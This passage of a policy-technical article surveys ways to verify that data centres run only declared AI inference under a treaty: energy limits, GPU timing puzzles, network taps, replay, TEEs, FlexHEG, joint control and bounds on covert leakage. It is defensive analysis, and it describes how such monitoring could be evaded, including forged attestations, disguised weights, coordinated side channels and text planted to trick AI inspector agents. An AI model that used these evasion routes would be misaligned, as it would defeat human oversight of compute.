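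The result is more encouraging when an operator trains at night while claiming that the chips are idle. An idle A100 drew about 60 to 100 watts, and its rated maximum is 400, so training at full power would be obvious. With h at zero, the energy limit leaves 26% of capacity for the operations that use the least energy, which multiply zeros and compute nothing useful. It leaves about 5% for operations that use as much energy as the tested language-model layers. Switching the chips off at night would leave no capacity for undeclared work, and a meter could easily confirm that they were off.

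These figures come from one type of GPU, and from the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter. An external meter would also measure losses in the power supply and cooling, which would loosen the limits. Kimpson and colleagues could not vary the clock speed, so the 116% may be too low. They offer no formula for a whole building, where the operator can choose how to spread the work over thousands of chips. However, they used only total energy. Changes in power over time might reveal the rhythm of training steps, which they leave to later work.

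### Puzzles for the chip

Instead of watching from outside, the verifier could give the chips work to do and time the answers. A chip that is busy with something else should answer late. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed four tests of this kind:

- **Hash puzzles.** The GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. This takes many attempts in parallel and a lot of memory.
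- **Repeated squaring.** The GPU squares very large numbers again and again. As with the hash chains in a memory wipe, extra processors do not help.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The GPU multiplies large tables of numbers on the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
- **Memory residency.** The GPU stores a block of random data and has to compute a hash from it at unpredictable moments. If the data are no longer in the GPU's own memory, fetching them causes a delay.

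The tests covered two generations of NVIDIA hardware, Turing and Hopper. On a T4, a small Turing card, a language model using 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the hash puzzles moderately, and one using 9 gigabytes slowed them more. Repeated squaring times varied much less than hash puzzle times, which depend on luck.

Random variation in solving times makes small amounts of hidden work hard to detect. The times followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average. The average over n puzzles therefore has an uncertainty of about 1/√n of its value, or 6% for the 300 puzzles in each test. The verifier would need 10,000 puzzles to reduce this to 1%, and every puzzle takes computing away from the service.

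A late answer also doesn't show what the chip was doing. Ordinary inference slowed the T4, and an agreement would permit that, so the verifier would need to know how much delay the declared work should cause. In a large cluster, an idle GPU could also answer in place of a busy one. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences to recognise the model of GPU, but they accept answers from another GPU of the same model. A cluster may have 200,000 GPUs of one model, so the verifier would have to test them all at once. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs, which seems right.

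Cryptography might offer a stronger guarantee. In an informal research note, one researcher asks whether an owner can prove that a GPU does very little besides a permitted job. The easiest case is a GPU that is supposed to do nothing. The verifier keeps the GPU's memory full of random data and queries it, as in a wipe, leaving almost no room for other work. In theory, a program could still use the full memory if it restored the data afterwards, though the researcher doubts that this would help a cheat much. A more practical problem is that the GPU could keep the random data on a drive, or let the server's CPU answer the queries.

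The note only sketches a method for a GPU that is doing a permitted job. The method relies on program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still runs but nobody can tell how it works, and the known ways of doing this would slow the job enormously. The researcher warns that the note probably contains major errors, and suspects it would be simpler for the two sides to install the servers jointly.

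### Taps between the racks

A tap at the edge of the data centre sees only the traffic that enters or leaves, so hidden training could exchange data between racks over the backend network without being recorded. Taps between the racks would make ordinary training easy to detect, because it sends much more data between them than inference does.

Hashing all the backend traffic would take a lot of computation, since this network carries far more data than the user-facing one. The verifier could instead fit passive splitters to every link and record only a few links at a time, without telling the prover which. Suppose it records 100 of 10,000 links and changes them every hour. A training run that uses all the links will appear in the records within the first hour. A hidden job that uses only one link has a 1% chance of being detected each hour, and a 95% chance of being detected within about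 300 hours.

But traffic volume alone is a weak test. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, warns that low-communication training methods can make each machine's computing and traffic look unrelated to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. Replay is less vulnerable because the prover must explain a recorded message, however small. Replay would require the prover to keep the backend records and be able to reproduce them, which is much harder during training than during chat.

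Taps between racks also miss any work that stays inside a rack, and one rack is enough to train a model of two or three billion parameters between wipes. Cankaya suggests the prover could also commit to samples or hashes of the model's intermediate values. These commitments would tie each record more closely to one computation, but they would not show that the chip did nothing else.

### Small inputs, small outputs, little work

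An agreement could also restrict the form of the work. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) call a workload compartmentalised if its traffic splits into input-output pairs in which the input and output are within their own size limits and producing the output from the input takes no more than a set amount of computing. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that training a frontier model cannot have it.

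In one example, the program and weights are frozen, and the prover commits to them in advance. To reproduce a reply, a checker then needs a modest amount of computing and at most about 2 megabytes of input for a million tokens. Reproducing the result of training on a trillion tokens would take a million times as much of both.

The operator could cut the training into steps as small as a chat reply, but each step has to start from the state the previous one left. For a model like Kimi K3, this state is 10 to 20 terabytes, or five to ten million times the 2-megabyte input. If the verifier allows only small inputs, the operator can't carry the state from one step to the next.

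This should allow the prover to do the replays on its own hardware, because the verifier only has to check hashes, sizes and running times, and never needs to see the weights or the code. But the frozen weights must be exempt from the size limit, which is a potential gap. If the prover could replace them every day, each replacement could contain another day's training.

Reinforcement learning with help from a secret site passes only part of this test. The cluster can produce as many attempts as the operator likes, since each looks like an ordinary chat, but the secret site cannot send the new weights back to the cluster. Even one of the three-gigabyte experts in Clymer's example is 1,500 times too large for a 2-megabyte limit. The cluster must therefore keep using the frozen model, whose attempts become less useful as the secret model diverges from it.

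The secret site can still train on the frozen model's attempts, which leave the cluster as legitimate replies. Clymer would limit unapproved output to 0.01% of the traffic, citing an experiment in which reinforcement learning began to work less well once the developers kept only one attempt in 16. That limit does not apply to replies the approved model wrote, so an agreement would need a separate rule about using an approved model to produce training data.

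Training in small pieces is a harder test of the limit. A low estimate from Lucid Computing is that training needs 8 bytes of state per parameter. At one byte per parameter, a three-gigabyte expert would need 24 gigabytes to train, or 12,000 times the limit, but a five-megabyte expert would need only 40 megabytes, or 20 times the limit. Reuter and colleagues claim that their protocols would stop a frontier training run even if it used algorithms designed to evade them, but this depends on nobody being able to build a strong model from pieces that small. The verifier could gain some margin by setting a lower limit for ordinary chats and allowing million-token inputs only on certain racks.

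Small experiments easily fit within the limits. With the model in Lucid Computing's example, processing a million tokens takes about 8 × 10^17 operations. If the operator used that many operations for training, at the usual 20 tokens of text per parameter, it could train a model with about 80 million parameters. Developers use models of that size to test ideas, even though they would be worthless as products, and the result of a test could be a single yes or no. Compartmentalisation therefore limits the size of each hidden job much better than the number of jobs.

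Lucid Computing's own design enforces a similar separation without replay. It divides the cluster into pods, each just large enough to serve an approved model, and limits each pod to one gigabit per second in each direction. A router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard for one pod to pass data to another specific pod. Training a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the one the pods serve, would require about 480 terabytes of state, enough to fill the fast memory of 36 pods. Lucid Computing estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times as much GPU time as it would on an unrestricted cluster.

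That estimate comes from an AI research tool, and nobody has built or attacked the design. The estimate also depends on the limit, so a limit of ten gigabits per second would reduce the 350 to 35. Lucid Computing acknowledges that the design is weaker against smaller models and entirely new training methods. The design would also do little against reinforcement learning with help from a secret site, because a terabyte of new weights could enter a pod in just over two hours. Random routing would not prevent this, since every pod would need the same weights.

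### Why no checker can recognise all training

If the replay runs on the verifier's hardware, the verifier can read the program, but no software can decide for every possible program whether it trains a model. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953 and which applies to any question about what a program does, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

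A perfect checker that could tell whether any program trains a model could also tell whether any program Q finishes. It would check a new program that runs Q and then trains a model, which happens only if Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide whether a program finishes for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

This is less of an obstacle in practice, because an agreement doesn't have to allow every program. It can require programs to have a restricted form, such as a fixed list of mathematical operations with no open-ended loops. Such a program always finishes, and a checker can trace where each number goes and determine whether the program changes any weights. The checker can also reject any program it can't analyze, though this will cause some false alarms. Replay already relies on a list of approved programs, which avoids the problem altogether.

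An approved program can still do undeclared work if it runs other programs. An AI agent often writes and runs code that is not on any approved list. Lucid Computing would therefore allow its pods only to answer requests. The model would describe the search or program to run, and a machine outside the pod would run it and send back the result as a new request. Developers would have to rebuild some of their software, and the outside machines would need their own computing limits, or the undeclared work would move there.

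## Would trusted chips or joint control of the building be simpler?

Network taps, replay and wipes need so much equipment because neither side trusts the other's chips. If both sides could trust the chips that run the model, or could run the building together, they could leave out much of that equipment.

### A chip that signs for its software

Many recent processors include a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Cloud companies offer TEEs to customers who want to keep their work private. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) asks whether TEEs could also verify compliance with an agreement on AI.

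A TEE can prove what software it is running, through a process called attestation:

1. As the server starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a record that software cannot rewrite.
2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The chip puts this number and the record into a report and signs it. The signing key has a certificate that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
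4. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, then compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

The random number prevents the prover from sending an old report. NVIDIA's H100 accelerators can sign their own reports, which the server attaches to the one from its main processor.

Attestation alone shows which software the chip loaded, but not which replies that software produced. To show this, the approved program could create a key inside the TEE and sign every reply with it. A gateway would then block anything without a valid signature. This would check every reply instead of a sample, and nobody would have to repeat the computation, so rounding differences would no longer matter. The agreement would still have to limit restarts, as it would under replay.

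Much of this technology is already on sale. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use TEEs in AI services that are meant to prove to users that the company cannot read their chats, so companies have a commercial reason to keep improving the technology. However, Gloria Z notes that the largest models do not fit in a single TEE, and that research on using TEEs for verification has so far involved small models on ordinary processors.

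### What the signature leaves out

A signed report covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited WhatsApp's design and found that incomplete measurement was a major source of weaknesses. If the chip hashes a program but not its settings, the prover can change how the program behaves without changing the hash. The software can also change after the chip has measured it. Careful engineering can fix most of these mistakes.

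It is harder to prove that the machine is doing nothing else. One server can run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and the prover could start a second one that never sends the verifier a report. Gloria Z gives the example of 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of their capacity went to hidden work, that work would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. The signature rule would not stop the hidden work, though it would keep the results from leaving as replies.

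The manufacturer's keys are a bigger problem between rival states. Anybody who obtains a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for software that no chip has run. Three American companies, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, issue the certificates for most of these chips. China would have to trust that the US government had never persuaded any of them to certify a false key.

The United States would have reason to worry too, because TEEs are designed mainly to resist software attacks, and under a treaty the attacker would own the building and have physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. With these keys, they could also make an AI job appear to run under NVIDIA's protections when it did not. Intel and AMD consider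 such physical attacks outside what TEEs are meant to prevent.

A stolen key is also worse for the verifier than a forged reply under replay. The verifier might check any given forged reply, but replies signed with a stolen key pass every time until the verifier discovers the theft and cancels the key.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is that hardware is hard to audit, and suggests several improvements. Chips could derive their identity from tiny physical differences between them, so the manufacturer would not have to install a secret. Reports could also require keys from several parties. Projects such as OpenTitan publish the designs of security chips, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use open designs. But a published design shows only what the factory was supposed to make, and inspectors may not be able to find a change as small as the altered doping that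 Cankaya describes.

TEEs are better suited to preventing theft by an intruder. A developer can withhold the key to its encrypted weights until it has checked the server's report, so a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it. The guards in this case also protect the chip, rather than work for the party that wants to break into it.

### A second chip to watch the first

The two sides could design an inspectable chip and attach it to the accelerator, so that they don't have to trust the accelerator itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this approach FlexHEG. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

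In the version they favour for strong guarantees, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data entering and leaving the accelerator. It works somewhat like a tap on every accelerator, but it can also stop the work. This would expose hidden training inside a rack, which a tap at the edge of the building misses. The processors could, for example, count the operations in a training run across many accelerators and confirm that the total stayed under a limit, without revealing the model.

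How strong the enclosure has to be depends on the opponent. Against a covert adversary, it only has to ensure that tampering with many devices would leave visible traces. A state willing to break the agreement openly would not care about traces, so the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone could get past it. Each false alarm would then destroy about $55,000 worth of hardware, at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million for a rack of 72 accelerators.

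The rules can change as AI changes, but only if enough of the parties named in advance approve. Each government would presumably want a veto, which could make it hard to close a loophole that benefited one of them.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the guarantee processor to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and late 2034, well after their goal of 2027. Even then, an operator could use the older chips for smaller jobs.

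Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster. It could replace the card that connects the accelerator to the network, or plug into a spare slot and read the accelerator's memory. But the owner could detach an added part more easily, and a sophisticated owner might feed false data to a card in a slot. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, its version of a TEE, blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory directly, so the verifier could not combine that mode with a processor that reads the memory unless NVIDIA changed the mode.

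Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside, which alone would leave a lot of room for hidden work. Their plan lists the more important parts as future projects, including the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the software that checks the rules automatically.

Another option is to monitor the accelerator's memory. Cankaya and colleagues list a proposal by Petrie and others to monitor traffic to the high-bandwidth memory with a chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with other chips. Inference only reads the model's weights, while training also has to write new ones, even when it sends very little over the network. A chiplet that monitored every read and write could in principle distinguish training from inference, and could hash the weights as they loaded to check them against the approved list.

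The chiplet would also have to account for everything else in the memory. The accelerator constantly writes caches for users' conversations, and an operator could disguise new weights as one of these. A job small enough to fit in the accelerator's on-chip memory might go unnoticed. The chiplet is still a proposal, and it would be hard to add to an existing accelerator because the memory is sealed inside the package. It would therefore probably take about as long to deploy as a built-in guarantee processor.

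### One technician from each side

The informal research note that sketched a cryptographic proof for GPUs also offers a much simpler plan. The two sides put all the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician together set up each one to run a known model. (Greenland is an odd choice of neutral ground, since the United States has a military base there.)

Joint control would largely solve the problem of secret software changes. Both technicians would see what they install, and the machines could refuse any later update that lacked both sides' approval. Neither country could forge replies or choose the random numbers behind them, because neither would run the machines alone as the prover does.

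The installation itself looks affordable. If a pair of workers took an hour to set up each tray of four accelerators, 25 pairs working 2,000 hours each could set up 200,000 accelerators in a year.

However, the technicians would be no better than anyone else at recognising a malicious chip. They could install the right program on a processor that had been secretly altered at the factory, and neither would notice. China would have more reason to worry about this, because American companies design most of the leading accelerators. Each side would probably still want taps on the outgoing cables.

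Bribery is also easier than it may seem. If the American government wanted to cheat, its own technician would help, so it would only have to bribe the Chinese one. Suppose it had bribed one in fifty Chinese technicians and managers paired the technicians at random. About 2% of the trays, holding 4,000 of the 200,000 accelerators, would be open to tampering. If a second random pair checked every installation and could detect what the first had done, the number of exposed accelerators would fall to about 80.

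The hardest part would be persuading states to move their hardware. At $4 million a rack, a fleet of 200,000 accelerators is worth about $11 billion, and whoever controlled the site could seize the fleet if relations broke down. Friedman reports roughly even odds that Plan A's agreement would fail, so neither government is likely to send its best chips abroad.

The two sides could leave the chips where they are and station joint crews in each country's data centres. The host could still expel the foreign crew and take full control at any time, but not secretly. This version of the plan seems more realistic, and it would require much the same guards and inspections as taps do. Cankaya makes physical security a prerequisite for the tap-and-replay design, so joint crews would help there too.

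Joint control would also make it harder to keep model weights secret. Anyone can download Llama 3.3 70B, the research note's example, but a company with secret weights would be giving a rival's technicians physical access to the machines that hold them. TEEs offer limited protection against people with such access.

### Cost and readiness

The table compares these approaches with taps, replay and wipes.

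| Approach | What both sides must trust | Existing chips | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEEs | The manufacturer's design, factory and keys | Yes, if recent | Little new hardware | In commercial use, but vulnerable to a hostile owner |
| Built-in FlexHEG | The guarantee processor and enclosure | No | Goal of 1–2% in typical conditions | 3.7 to 7.9 years after work starts |
| Added FlexHEG | The same, and that nobody detached it | Yes | Same goal | Mostly research |
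| Memory chiplet | The chiplet and its maker | No | Unknown | Proposal |
| Joint control | The chips and each side's own staff | Yes | Moving, housing and guarding the chips | Little new technology, but a difficult political agreement |
| Taps, replay and wipes | Glass splitters, guards and each side's own devices | Yes | Under 2% for equipment, plus guards and downtime | Many parts exist, but no complete system |

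Cost is unlikely to decide the choice. The 1–2% for FlexHEG is Petrie and Aarne's rough guess at what developers would accept in typical conditions, not an estimate of what it would cost. They think developers might accept 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political support. The figure for taps, replay and wipes is the sum of the estimates for taps, enclosures, stored records and replaying one reply in 1,000. It leaves out the wipes, which would take another 12% of the chips' time at 43 minutes every six hours.

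Readiness varies much more. Amodo has published a status report on the engineering that taps and replay would need. According to *Fides*, the report grades 17 workstreams: four are active, six have not started, seven are not on track, and memory wipes are uncertain. Counting memory wipes as one workstream, the total is 18, so either a number is wrong or two categories overlap.

The algorithms are further along than the work of turning them into a secure system. Lucid Computing reports that Amodo's "not on track" grades cover the security of the replay machines, the reporting of results, and physical security and audits. Attempts to break a replay system have not started. No similar scorecard seems to exist for FlexHEG or joint control, and they might do no better if someone divided them into 17 parts and graded each one.

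In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification, and that technical research aimed at international agreements has cost less than £15 million so far. The writer runs Amodo and is asking the British government to fund such work, so has an interest in describing the field as small and promising. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a lack of money may explain the poor grades as much as the difficulty of the problems does.

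Lucid Computing plans to test several approaches together on two servers with eight H100s each. TEEs will attest the software and the model. A separate card, similar to one of the add-on guarantee processors that Petrie and Aarne suggest, will start before the server, check its firmware and sign power readings. Other devices will restrict network traffic, and another machine will compare all the evidence with the declared work. Someone who forged an attestation would still have to make the power and network readings match the declared work.

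An independent team at the research institute hosting the servers will try to forge attestations, fake power readings and tamper with the equipment. Lucid Computing will not see the test plan in advance and has agreed to publish the failures. It expects the project to take 18 months. It does not consider the system good enough for a treaty, and says that scaling it up from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem.

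## What do completeness arguments and formal proofs guarantee?

Taps, replay, enclosures and wipes each block some of the ways a forbidden result could get out of a cluster. To make a claim about the whole cluster, the verifier has to combine them into one argument. The argument itself is short, and most of the difficulty lies in its premises:

1. Every path out of the cluster either runs through a tap or has a known limit on how fast it can carry data.
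2. The prover cannot change a record after committing to it.
3. The prover cannot predict which records the verifier will check.
4. Replay is faithful. A record passes only if an approved program could have produced it from recorded inputs, and the verifier knows how many different versions would have passed.
5. Each wipe clears all memory except a known remainder.
6. After a wipe, the racks load only approved files, apart from what can arrive over a connection with a known limit.

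Suppose all six are true, and some unapproved information leaves the cluster during a certain period. By the first premise, it went through a tap or along a limited path. If it went through a tap, it was either in the content of a message or in something about the message, such as when it was sent. If it was in the content, the record would either pass a replay or fail one. This gives four possibilities, so

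unexplained output ≤ S + P + V + F

S is the information that physical side channels can carry, and P is the information that the pattern of traffic can carry, including faked failures. V is the information the prover can send by choosing among versions that would all pass. F is the content of forged records that would have failed a replay but that the verifier never checked. The second and third premises keep F small, because the prover can neither replace a forged record with a good one later nor forge only the records that won't be checked.

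The last two premises limit how much is still in the cluster to leak.

Adding the terms is safe if each one counts possibilities. Suppose the side channels could deliver any of eight distinguishable signals (three bits), and the verifier would have accepted any of four versions of the replies (two bits). A receiver who gets both sees one of at most 32 combinations, or five bits. The prover cannot exceed five bits by coordinating the two channels.

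### One day at full load

The table applies the sum to a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that runs at full load for a day.

| Term | Approximate replay | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| Choices among replies that pass (V) | 432 GB | 0 |
| Physical side channels (S) | 19 GB | 19 GB |
| Pattern of traffic (P) | 2 MB | 2 MB |
| Total | 451 GB | 19 GB |

The first row uses the 0.1 bits per token that Cankaya and colleagues derive from the tests by Rinberg and colleagues. The second assumes that each of 350 groups of racks leaks the five kilobits per second that MIRI expects. The third doubles Cankaya's guess of 100 bits per second for the cables of 100,000 GPUs. The zero for exact replay holds only if the prover cannot choose the seeds, batch sizes or labels.

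With approximate replay, choices among acceptable replies make up 96% of the daily leakage, and the terabyte of forbidden weights could leave in just over two days. With exact replay, nearly all the leakage is through side channels, and the terabyte takes about 53 days. Better wardens would then reduce the leakage by almost nothing until the walls and filters improved. If side channels across the whole site leaked only five kilobits per second, total leakage would fall to 56 megabytes a day, and the terabyte would take 49 years.

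The small figure for P depends on the warden fixing the number and order of packets. If the warden didn't fix the order, the order alone could carry up to 600 megabits per second on each link, far more than everything in the table combined.

Daily wipes should limit the leakage of any one file to one day's worth. But if one gibibyte on each tray is left unwiped, that adds up to about 54 terabytes across the fleet, and the file could survive there for all 53 days. The fifth premise therefore limits this file's leakage only if the prover can also show that the unwiped space contains known software.

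The table leaves out F, the term for forged replies, because it has no worst-case limit. The other terms are worst-case rates that the prover cannot exceed with any code if the premises are true, but a very lucky prover could forge replies all day without the verifier picking one to replay. If the verifier replays one reply in 1,000, it has a 95% chance of catching a forgery before 51 megabytes of forged replies have gone out. For the site that leaks 56 megabytes a day through other channels, adding the two figures would not give a maximum of 107 megabytes. The verifier can only say that the other channels carried at most 56 megabytes, and that anyone who forged 51 megabytes of replies had a 5% chance of escaping detection.

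Confidence falls when the verifier combines several statistical claims. If it has 95% confidence in each of three claims, about the replies, the wipes and the inspected racks, it can only claim at least 85% confidence that all three are true. With 99% confidence in each, it can claim at least 97%.

The evidence that these rates are worst-case is also weak. One rate comes from tests on models with at most 30 billion parameters, one from three weeks of desk research, and one is a guess. The inequality is sound, but nobody has yet measured its inputs on a real cluster.

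### From confinement to counting bits

Computer scientists have worked on this kind of problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants to stop the program from passing the data on. The program could write the data to a file, send it in a message, or hide it in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel.

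The bill is harder to deal with than the file because the program has to send a bill, just as a chat model has to send replies. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the program puts into such channels, which is roughly what an active warden does to packet headers. He expected this to take a lot of resources. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information the covert channels could carry.

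In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise definition of a system with no leaks at all. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To test this, take the full history of commands, delete the first group's commands and run the system again. The second group must see exactly the same outputs:

output(history) = output(history without the first group's commands)

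For the cluster, the first group is the night shift that runs the forbidden training, and the second is everyone outside. The system fails the test if removing the forbidden training would change any outgoing packet. Exact replay applies this test to the text of one reply at a time, because the machines in the checking room reproduce the reply and have never done the forbidden training.

No real cluster could pass the full test, because training warms the building and someone outside could measure the heat. Quantitative information flow measures the leak in bits instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. If an outside observer can distinguish at most N outcomes, the leak is at most log₂ N bits. A leak of L bits can raise the observer's chance of guessing the secret by a factor of at most 2^L. After a leak of 246 bits, the observer has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing a random 256-bit key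 on the first try.

A verifier who reports only average leakage could miss a serious risk. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Geoffrey Smith, 2009) compares two kinds of program that leak about the same amount on average. The first always reveals an eighth of the key, which leaves 224 bits of a 256-bit key unknown, too many for anyone to guess. The second reveals the whole key one time in eight.

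*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies this kind of counting to each token. By the usual measure, a token to which the approved computation assigns a 50% probability contains one unexplained bit, and a token with a 99% probability contains about 0.014 bits.

### How slow is slow enough

Governments have accepted small leaks before. The US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computers in 1983 and revised them in 1985. People called the document the Orange Book, after its cover. It set three thresholds for covert channels:

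- A channel faster than 100 bits per second counted as high-bandwidth. Many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print.
- A channel slower than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings.
- Wherever possible, operators should be able to audit the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

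By this standard, Cankaya's guess for the cables is at the high-bandwidth threshold, and the five kilobits per second from one group of racks is 50 times that threshold. However, the thresholds make sense only for secrets of a certain size. At the acceptable rate of one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes, while the terabyte of weights takes about 250,000 years. That rate was arguably too high for keys, and it is needlessly strict for large models.

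The auditing rule is more useful for a treaty. If closing a channel would slow honest work too much, the verifier may be able to leave it open and watch for misuse. The verifier would also have to add up the leak rates of all the channels, because a thousand channels of one bit per second each would leak a kilobit per second.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

The Orange Book's highest rating required formal methods, which use mathematics to show that a system has certain properties. The best-known modern example is seL4, a small kernel (the core program of an operating system, which controls memory, processor time and communication between other programs). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its code does what its specification requires. The project took about 20 person-years.

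*seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray et al., 2013) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of noninterference for the seL4 kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The proof shows that when the kernel divides a machine into partitions, one partition can affect what another sees only through connections that the configuration permits. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible sequence of commands.

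The proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware are correct. It also requires a restrictive configuration in which partitions run on a fixed schedule and devices cannot interrupt them.

The proof does not cover timing. Two partitions on one processor may share a cache, a small fast memory. One can fill the cache or leave it alone, and the other can tell which by timing its own work. David Cock and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of measurements of two timing channels on seL4 for *The Last Mile* (2014). They found that defences that had worked very well on older processors were less effective on newer ones, which had also introduced additional channels.

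Hardware flaws discovered years later can also show that a proof's assumptions were false. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read memory that the hardware was supposed to protect. A proof that assumes correct hardware is still logically valid, but its guarantee does not apply to processors with such a flaw.

Under a treaty, proofs would probably be most useful for small devices that control what may pass. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research design in which a small, simple device called a sentry checks a processor's work before releasing any output. The prototype's logic took only 3,543 lines of hardware description, so a full proof may be realistic, whereas the software that runs a large AI model is far bigger. Even a perfect proof for the sentry would not rule out a second cable out of the building that bypasses it. Similarly,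 a zero-knowledge proof does not show that its programmers wrote down the right equations.

### Where the sum can fail

The first premise requires a complete list of the paths out of the cluster. MIRI claims that the independent physical channels are finite in number and that a verifier can cover them all, but calls this a strong claim and asks readers to challenge it. The survey even includes gravitational waves, which it dismisses as too slow. It groups channels by how a signal can travel, so a new attack will probably fit one of its categories. Inspectors could still miss a particular route. For example, optical fibre is on the list, but the verifier's plan of the building would not show an undeclared fibre inside a wall.

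Adding up separately calculated limits can also give too low a total. If two hidden transmitters send the same radio signal in step, they can double the amplitude at a receiver and quadruple the power. For a signal far below the noise, the Shannon–Hartley limit rises almost in proportion to the power, so with the same noise, two transmitters can carry four times as much data as one, and ten can carry up to a hundred times as much. Lining up signals from many racks would be difficult, but S should be a limit for the whole site with everything transmitting together.

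One leak can also make another larger. Rinberg and colleagues prove their tighter limits only for an accomplice who does not know the random seeds. If a service derived all its seeds from a single 256-bit number, a radio leak of five kilobits per second could reveal that number in about a twentieth of a second. The verifier would then have to use the looser limit for the replies.

A total in bits does not measure what the bits are worth. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model stolen over months or years may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. This argument is reasonable for weights, but not for short research findings. Cankaya and colleagues also consider bulk theft a smaller remaining risk than hidden computing combined with a very small signal.

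Harmful replies, such as propaganda for a covert influence campaign, can satisfy every premise if an approved program produced them. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude models that reveal their own weights as part of their intended behaviour. Cankaya proposes using AI "inspector agents" to read the replayed material and look for forbidden uses. One published design allows the inspector only four answers (true, false, unsure or error), so each answer can reveal at most two bits. But the inspected text could contain instructions meant to trick the inspector, and nobody can put a firm limit on how often such a system will be wrong.

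The prover can also build a copy of the whole system and practise on it. Cankaya expects that a state would use only attacks that had worked reliably in rehearsal. Each attack would still have to defeat every layer at once. If the prover switched off a monitor, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped, so the prover would have to make the monitor produce believable records. The verifier might recheck those records years later with better software. Rehearsal doesn't help the prover guess the next random sample, so the third premise should hold up better than the others. Rehearsal is a much greater threat to the first premise, because the prover can practise against copies of the sensors.

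### A fault or a cheat

A failed check does not show why it failed. Cankaya gives the examples of a cheating prover, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and checking software that misjudged an unusual case. How seriously the verifier should take a failure depends on how often honest records fail and how common cheating is.

Suppose an agreement covers 100 sites, and the verifier checks 3,200 replies a day at each. If one site forges one reply in 1,000, and forged replies always fail the check, the verifier will find about 3.2 forgeries a day, mixed in with false alarms from all 100 sites.

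| Honest checks that fail | False alarms per day | Failed checks that are forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,200 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 32 | 9% |
| One in a million | 0.3 | 91% |

Karvonen and colleagues report much of their detection performance at a false-alarm rate of 1% per batch of tokens. The 0.01% rate from Rinberg and colleagues is per token, so the rate for whole replies would be higher.

The verifier can do better by counting failures at each site. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest site has about 32 failures a day and the cheating site about 35. The count normally varies by five or six from day to day, so the verifier would need about four weeks to see the difference clearly. At 74 gigabytes of forged text a day, the cheating site would send out the full terabyte of weights in two weeks. A high false-alarm rate therefore makes F much larger than it would be if every failed check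 exposed the cheat.

At 0.01%, four failures in one day would be a strong warning but would not justify an immediate accusation. The cheating site would reach four on about half of all days, and an honest site about once in eight years. But with about 100 honest sites, one of them would reach four roughly once a month.

These calculations assume that honest failures are independent, but one bug can cause many failures. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's own service that systematically kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. An honest operator with such a bug would repeatedly fail checks. A dishonest operator could also introduce a similar bug on purpose and claim it was an engineering mistake.

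Exact replay, as described in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, would help a great deal because rounding could no longer explain a mismatch. Hardware faults and mistakes in the logs could still cause one. If a hardware fault occurred in the checking room, a second replay will pass, but if it occurred in the original run, every replay will fail because the machines repeat the correct computation and not the error.

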